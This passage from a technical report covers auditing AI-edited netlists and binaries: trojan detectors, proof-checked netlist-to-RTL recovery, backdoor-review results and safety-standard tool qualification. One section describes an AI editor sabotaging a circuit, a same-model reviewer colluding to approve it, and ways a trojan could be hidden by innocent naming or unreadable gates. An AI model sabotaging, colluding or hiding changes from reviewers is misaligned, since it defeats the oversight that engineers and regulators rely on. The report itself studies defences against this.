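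About 80% of the modules contained a trojan, which inflates the headline score. The published figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of the clean modules. At that rate, it would raise about 400 false alarms on 10,000 modules that included 10 trojans.

GPT-4.1 wrote every trojan, while the clean designs came from public code and teaching materials, so the classifier may have learned to recognise GPT-4.1's style rather than harmful edits. It would then be useless for auditing AI edits, because it would flag all of them. A better test would include harmless edits by GPT-4.1 and trojans written by people or other models.

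### A readable version with a proof

Two systems published in November 2026 use language models to recover readable RTL from gate-level netlists. In both, the model writes a shorter description of the circuit instead of judging whether the circuit is safe. A conventional tool accepts the description only if it behaves exactly like the netlist.

Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, call their system LOCA. They present it as an attack, since a thief could use it to understand a stolen design, but an auditor could use it in the same way. It has four main steps:

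1. A conventional program groups related registers, such as the bits of one counter, and cuts out all the logic that determines their next values. It splits any piece with more than 600 gates.
2. Each piece goes to a separate AI agent, which rewrites it as compact RTL without seeing the rest of the netlist. An equivalence checker either proves the rewrite correct or returns a counterexample. The agent can try again twice.
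3. More agents combine and simplify the pieces, and the checker compares each new version with the previous one.
4. The checker compares the final RTL with the original netlist.

If an agent fails, the system keeps the original gates for that piece, so an error makes the result harder to read but not wrong, as long as the checker is sound.

The altered adder that returns 0 for 9 + 6 shows why this is useful. An agent that sees its gates might reasonably write `y = a + b`. The checker would reject this and return 9 and 6, the inputs that trigger the trojan, as a counterexample. The agent would then have to add the exception to its RTL, where a reader can see it, or leave the gates as they are. An AI reviewer that gave only an opinion might also have called the circuit an adder, and no check would have caught the mistake. The auditor should keep the rejected attempts, because a counterexample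 to such a sensible guess needs explaining.

A plain copy of the gates would also pass the check, so Efe and colleagues measure how much the agents have simplified the circuit. They count the basic logical operators, such as AND, OR and NOT:

R = 1 − (operators in the recovered RTL ÷ operators in the netlist)

A copy has R = 0. A run succeeds if the checker proves the RTL equivalent and R is above 60%.

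LOCA succeeded at least once with 17 of the 21 combinations of model and design that the researchers tried, compared with six when the model received the whole netlist at once. The table gives some examples. The first four rows are for Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model.

| Circuit | Gates | Successes, whole netlist | Successes, LOCA | Typical cost of a LOCA run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up/down counter | 110 | 0 of 13 | 10 of 10 | $0.04 |
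| Small controller (b10) | 111 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 10 | $0.28 |
| Memory buffer | 486 | 0 of 13 | 10 of 10 | $0.28 |
| Serial controller | 882 | 0 of 13 | 9 of 10 | $0.71 |
| Very small processor (GPT-6.1-sol) | 1,648 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | $5.89 |
| DES encryption (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 3,375 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | $5.15 |

Size isn't the only difficulty. Haiku failed every time on a controller with 111 gates, although GPT-6.1-sol succeeded on it in all three runs. Where the system cuts the netlist also matters, since none of the other divisions the researchers tried led to a success. On five designs held back until the end, stronger models did well even without LOCA. Sonnet succeeded in 36 of 50 attempts with the whole netlist and in 13 of 15 with LOCA.

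Results from the whole netlist also depended more on how a circuit was encoded. When the researchers changed how one circuit numbered its internal states, without changing what it did, Haiku's successes fell from ten out of ten to one. With LOCA, all five runs on the changed circuit succeeded. The researchers also altered the behaviour of a public design. Sonnet had recovered the original from the whole netlist in four of five attempts, perhaps partly from memory, but failed on the altered version all five times. Haiku with LOCA recovered the altered version in all three runs.

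The readable versions seem to help an AI reader. Haiku correctly answered 44% of questions about a circuit's behaviour when it saw a version close to the gates, 82% to 87% with a well-simplified version, and 79% with the designers' own RTL. The test covered only one circuit and included no human readers.

*RTLREX* handles much larger circuits, but only combinational ones, which have no registers. Its language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, chooses inputs to test, guesses the arithmetic and revises the guess when it fails. In one circuit, two numbers that added up to 511 contributed 511 to the result, but two that added up to 512 contributed −512. The model worked out that the circuit stored the sum as a signed 10-bit number, whose maximum is 511. Someone skimming the gates could easily have missed this and written an ordinary addition.

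*RTLREX* recovered readable RTL for all 30 netlists from a 2022 design contest and proved every one equivalent. Two earlier tools had managed 23 and 26. The largest netlist had 91,584 gates and computed a sum of 13 products. These circuits suit the method because each has a short arithmetic description to find. The system also produced correct RTL for all 100 circuits for which it received a complete table of inputs and outputs, but in 20 cases the RTL was a large amount of single-bit logic that reveals little about the circuit's purpose.

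The checker can also run out of time, in which case *RTLREX* reports "unknown" and the RTL doesn't count as verified. One of the earlier tools reported a match whenever it had found no counterexample before the time limit, so an auditor needs to know what a "pass" means in each tool. Twelve of the 30 contest proofs needed more than the standard procedure.

Neither system is close to handling a whole chip. The largest circuit LOCA's final version succeeded on had 4,909 gates, and it succeeded in one run out of four. An earlier version recovered part of an old Intel processor with 20,794 gates, in one run out of two. LOCA also requires the circuit to have a single clock, and the auditor has to know what every type of gate does, because if a gate labelled AND is really an OR, the proof applies to a different circuit.

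The proof doesn't cover names, either. LOCA hides the original names from the agents, which then invent their own. An agent could call a trojan's counter `error_count`, and the RTL would still pass every check. A reader should treat the names as guesses and use the logic to work out what the circuit does.

Auditors of binaries can't yet expect the same protection. Kohli and colleagues found that a language model cleaning up decompiled code may slightly change what the code does, and that no routine check will catch the difference.

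### Shared blind spots

An AI reviewer may miss the faults that the AI editor introduces, especially if both are the same model. The BinaryAudit results give some idea of the size of this problem, because each model tried each task three times.

If each of a model's three runs had an independent 49% chance of success on every task, all three would agree on about five of the 19 backdoor tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs agreed on 13, and Claude Opus 4.6's agreed on 10, according to Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6*. Some backdoors are easier than others, which explains part of this agreement, but the agreement still means that asking the same model again adds much less than an independent opinion would.

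Using a different model helps more. Gemini never found seven of the backdoors, and Claude never found six. The two models would share about two of these misses if their failures were unrelated, and about six if they had the same weaknesses. They share three, so they seem to fail mostly on different tasks, though 19 tasks are too few to be sure.

In six runs per file, the two models together found 16 of the 19 backdoors at least once, but they also failed at least one run on five of the eight clean files. Adding reviewers and acting on every alarm finds more backdoors but produces more false alarms. Acting only when the reviewers agree reduces both.

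Agreement between answers doesn't prove them correct, either. In a separate experiment by Efe and colleagues, models tried to work out a secret value from a circuit, and Haiku gave the same wrong answer in all ten attempts. GPT-6.1-sol was right in 69 of 120 attempts on this kind of problem, while the Claude models were right in six of 150. An auditor who used only Claude models would have seen some errors repeated very consistently. Models from different developers can also share an error, as the *NoTB* trial showed.

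There is less evidence about how well a model detects deliberate sabotage by a closely related one. *TrojanLoC* reports that GPT-4o found 94% of the trojans written by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model. This is mildly encouraging, but the researchers had asked GPT-4.1 for clearly recognisable trojans, and GPT-4o had no reason to let them through. A model trying to get sabotage past review could write something less obvious, and a second copy of that model might share its aims and knowingly approve the change.

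Recovering RTL with a proof is safer here because the equivalence checker isn't a language model and can't collude with one. Even if the same model sabotaged the netlist and then rewrote it as RTL, the checker would reject any version that left out the trojan. The model could still give the trojan an innocent name or deliberately leave it as unreadable gates. Honest agents often fail to simplify gates too, so leftover gates are only weak evidence of sabotage, but an auditor with limited time should read them first.

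## What safety standards require when nobody reads a tool's output

Aircraft and car makers have long depended on tools whose output hardly anyone reads, such as compilers. Their safety standards allow this if either someone verifies the output or the company qualifies the tool, which means showing that the tool itself is reliable enough. Committees wrote these standards with conventional tools in mind, but the same choice applies to an AI system that edits a binary or a netlist.

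### Aircraft software

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, published in 2011. FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US aviation regulator, accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to comply with the law. Software gets a level from A to D based on how serious a failure would be, with A the most serious.

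A tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output, according to *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, which advises users of the standard. Most projects don't qualify their compiler, even though it produces the instructions the aircraft will run, because they test the compiled program, which counts as verifying the compiler's output.

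Developers could use the same argument for an AI system that edits the binary, if they repeated the tests afterwards. But passing the tests is weaker evidence for a one-off edit than for a long-used compiler, and the standard is designed mainly to address accidental errors, not sabotage.

If nobody verifies the output, the company has to qualify the tool under a companion standard, DO-330. The tool qualification level (TQL) depends on the software's level and on what could go wrong, as in this table from LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*:

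| What could go wrong | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Tool could miss an error, and the team skips other work because of its result | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Tool could only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14. A program that turns diagrams into Level A source code is a TQL-1 tool if nobody compares the code with the diagrams. At TQL-5, the company doesn't have to provide evidence of how the tool was developed. At the other four levels, as the Forum for Aeronautical Software explains in another paper, the tools that helped to build or check the qualified tool may need qualification too, again depending on whether anyone verifies their output.

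### Object code that doesn't come from the source

Level A software has an extra requirement that developers separately verify any code they can't trace to a source statement, whether a compiler, a linker or something else added it. Morton writes in *Object Code Verification and DO-178C Objective A7-9* that this has been required since 1992, but that the standard's summary tables left it out until DO-178C.

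The usual example is an array-bounds check. Suppose a program stores ten numbers in positions 0 to 9, and its source code reads the number in position `i`. Some compilers add instructions that compare `i` with 9 and jump to an error routine if `i` is larger. The source contains no such comparison or jump. A reviewer has to confirm that the limit is 9, not 10, and that the instructions compare the right variable.

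Developers first have to find the added code. They usually compile a sample program containing the same kinds of statement as the real one, then compare the compiled instructions with the source, often by hand. This assumes the compiler always translates a given kind of statement the same way, which Morton points out is somewhat risky even with a conventional compiler.

The assumption has no basis when an AI system edits binaries, so developers would have to examine the binary. One permitted way is to read the whole program in assembly. Another is to measure which instructions run during tests based on the software's requirements. Morton's employer, LDRA, sells tools for this second method.

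The measurement could expose a hidden branch, much as BlueChip finds idle logic in a circuit, but not a changed value. If an AI system replaced the 12 in `globvar` with 13, the same instructions would run, and only a test that checked the sum would fail.

### Aircraft hardware and road vehicles

DO-254, the corresponding standard for aircraft electronics, also exempts a tool from qualification if someone independently assesses its output. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215 tool qualification document* explains that DO-330 isn't limited to aircraft software and each industry can set its own criteria for using it. *DO-330 Introduction*, by the aviation consultancy AFuzion, includes DO-254 among the standards DO-330 works with.

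ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, makes the exemption part of a formal classification. Engineers first decide whether a fault in the tool could introduce a safety error or let one through. If so, they estimate how likely the error is to be prevented or caught. The two answers determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

| Could the tool introduce or miss a safety error? | Confidence that the error would be prevented or caught | Level | Qualification |
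|---|---|---|---|
| No (TI1) | Any | TCL1 | Not needed |
| Yes (TI2) | High (TD1) | TCL1 | Not needed |
| Yes (TI2) | Medium (TD2) | TCL2 | Needed |
| Yes (TI2) | Lower (TD3) | TCL3 | Needed |

Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* gives the definitions behind these classes. Most chip-design tools can introduce or miss errors, according to OneSpin's *Demystifying EDA support for ISO 26262 tool qualification*, so their level depends mainly on what happens to their output. Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* places a tool in the top class if the user's existing process is highly likely to detect its errors.

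### Classifying an AI system that rewrites RTL

Suppose a company asks an AI system to rewrite the RTL of a brake controller to reduce its chip area. The system could introduce a safety error, so its tool impact is TI2 whatever the company does next.

Engineers who only rerun an ordinary test suite can't justify high confidence that they will catch a mistake. In the *NotSoTiny* trial, for example, almost all the AI-written modules passed the projects' own tests, but far fewer passed an equivalence check. A good test suite might justify TD2. Otherwise, the class is TD3. The company has to qualify the AI system in both cases.

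Now suppose the company accepts a rewrite only after an independent equivalence checker has proved that it matches the reviewed RTL for every permitted input. The checker is very likely to catch an error in the logic. The company can therefore argue for TD1, which puts the AI system in TCL1 and removes the need to qualify it, even though the AI system and its rewrite are the same as before.

The argument works only if the check covers the whole change and someone other than the AI system controls the checker's assumptions and black boxes. The checker would accept a rewrite that removed backup copies of important logic. To catch that, the company needs another test, such as disabling one copy in simulation and confirming that the controller still works. Any new function needs separate evidence.

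The equivalence checker now needs its own classification. It could miss an error that nothing later would catch, so the company may have to qualify it. Qualifying the checker is much easier than qualifying the AI system, because the checker does one well-defined job and its developers can describe how it works. At Level A, the criteria for aircraft software would require TQL-1 for an AI editor with unverified output, but only TQL-5 for a tool that just checks the editor's work, or TQL-4 if the team used the result to skip other verification.

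### Why AI tools fit qualification badly

Qualification applies to a particular version of a tool, used in a particular way. Under the FAA's circular, a company that changes a qualified tool or its operating environment has to analyse the effects and may have to verify or qualify the tool again. Suppliers of language models often release new versions, and a company that uses a model over the internet may not control when the model changes.

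A company can avoid some of this by keeping one version of a model on its own computers and choosing settings that make the same input give the same output. Neither step makes the model predictable on new inputs, which include every new design. Even a slightly different request can produce a different edit.

The higher qualification levels also require evidence of how the tool was developed. Developers of a conventional tool can show which lines of code fulfil each requirement, but nobody can point to the part of a language model that makes it preserve the carry in an adder. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, warns that the behaviour of systems trained on data may be difficult to describe fully through requirements, and that these systems may be sensitive to model updates.

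None of this matters much if the company verifies the output. A stored netlist doesn't change when the supplier updates the model, and a proof about it remains valid after the supplier withdraws the model. But the company then has to verify every edit, whereas a qualified tool can run many times without further checks.

The rules may be too weak for AI reviewers. A reviewer can't insert an error, so it could fall under TQL-5, which doesn't require a company to show how the tool was developed. That is reasonable for a simple tool whose failures are easy to predict. But the best models in BinaryAudit found only about half of the backdoors, and a company couldn't easily predict which ones a reviewer would miss in a new program.

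### What regulators and standards bodies have said

EASA endorsed the old rule for AI tools in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. It wrote that tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". Spot checks or a review by the same model wouldn't meet that condition. If a safety-related activity relies on an output without such verification, the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper is a contribution to international discussion and has no legal force.

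EASA is still developing more detailed rules. In November 2025, it proposed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, it invited comments on a new concept paper that extends its guidance to operations where no human user may be present (EASA, 2026). These documents are mainly about AI systems used in aviation itself, but Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "trustworthy AI tools" as a separate part of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027.

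A draft international standard, ISO/IEC TS 22440, addresses the question more directly. Its scope, as published by the British standards body BSI, includes using AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, reports that the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also reports that aviation committees in Europe and the US planned to publish a joint AI standard, ED-324/ARP6983, at the end of 2026.

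Governments that buy sensitive chips are also concerned about who can change the design. The US Defense Department accredits trusted suppliers for several stages of chip production, including design. Accreditation makes it harder for an outsider to alter a circuit, but it doesn't verify edits made by an accredited company's own AI system.

### The objection on cost

Drone developers have complained that tool qualification limits their choice of tools and holds back innovation. The Forum for Aeronautical Software replied that DO-330 is less daunting than it looks. Many tools need no qualification, most others are at TQL-5, and vendors often sell ready-made qualification packages.

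This answer works well for simulators and checkers, but less well for an AI system that edits Level A software, because that system must meet all 76 objectives unless someone verifies its output. The rules can also discourage improvements. Morton notes that teams cite the cost of repeating the object-code analysis as a reason not to update a compiler, even when there are good reasons to do so.

The cost of verification depends on the kind of edit. A company whose circuits suit quick equivalence checks, as some of Intel's arithmetic units did, has little reason to object to that cost. For a GPU kernel full of floating-point loops, no comparable proof is available, and verification may cost more than the edit saves. But the company then lacks good evidence that the edit is correct, so the expense is a poor reason to skip the check.

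### Who answers for a change to a compiler

The volunteers and companies that develop open-source compilers don't have to follow these safety standards. They have made their own rules for AI-written changes, largely because reviewers' time is scarce. LLVM's developers adopted a policy after seeing more nuisance contributions written with language models during 2025.

LLVM's policy allows AI-written code, but a person must read and review all of it before asking anyone else to do so. That person is the author, is fully accountable for the change, and must be able to answer questions about it. Contributors must also label substantial AI-generated content. Agents may not act in the project's online spaces without human approval, except for a bot that maintains some of the build files. The policy gives an Alive2 proof as an example of a "strong signal of value and correctness", so a contributor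 can offer evidence that doesn't depend on anyone reading the code.

GCC's stricter *AI Policy*, announced in July 2026, bars any "legally significant" contribution that contains or derives from a language model's output. lechynte (2026) explains in *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* that this means roughly 15 lines or more, the point at which copyright matters. Maintainers may accept shorter changes and AI-written test cases. Contributors may also use AI to find bugs and help with reviews. A person who understands the change must submit it, and a person must decide whether to include it. GCC will review the policy by the start of 2027.

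The 15-line limit makes sense for copyright but is a poor measure of risk. Adding the three letters `nsw` to an instruction can make a correct program wrong. Test cases also need careful review, because a test with the wrong expected answer can make a faulty compiler look correct.

Requiring a person to take responsibility for a change doesn't ensure that they understand it. Nelson (2026) introduces a policy for the Rust compiler's main repository in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, and writes that polished work no longer indicates effort and understanding. Reviewers used to treat careful code as a sign that its author had thought about it, but now they may have to question the author or ask for a proof.

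These policies cover changes to the compilers' own source. They don't apply when a company uses an AI system to edit the IR or binary that a compiler produced. Both LLVM and GCC come without a warranty, so a contributor's accountability to the project gives users no guarantee. An aircraft maker that compiles its software with either is still responsible for showing the regulator that the result is safe.
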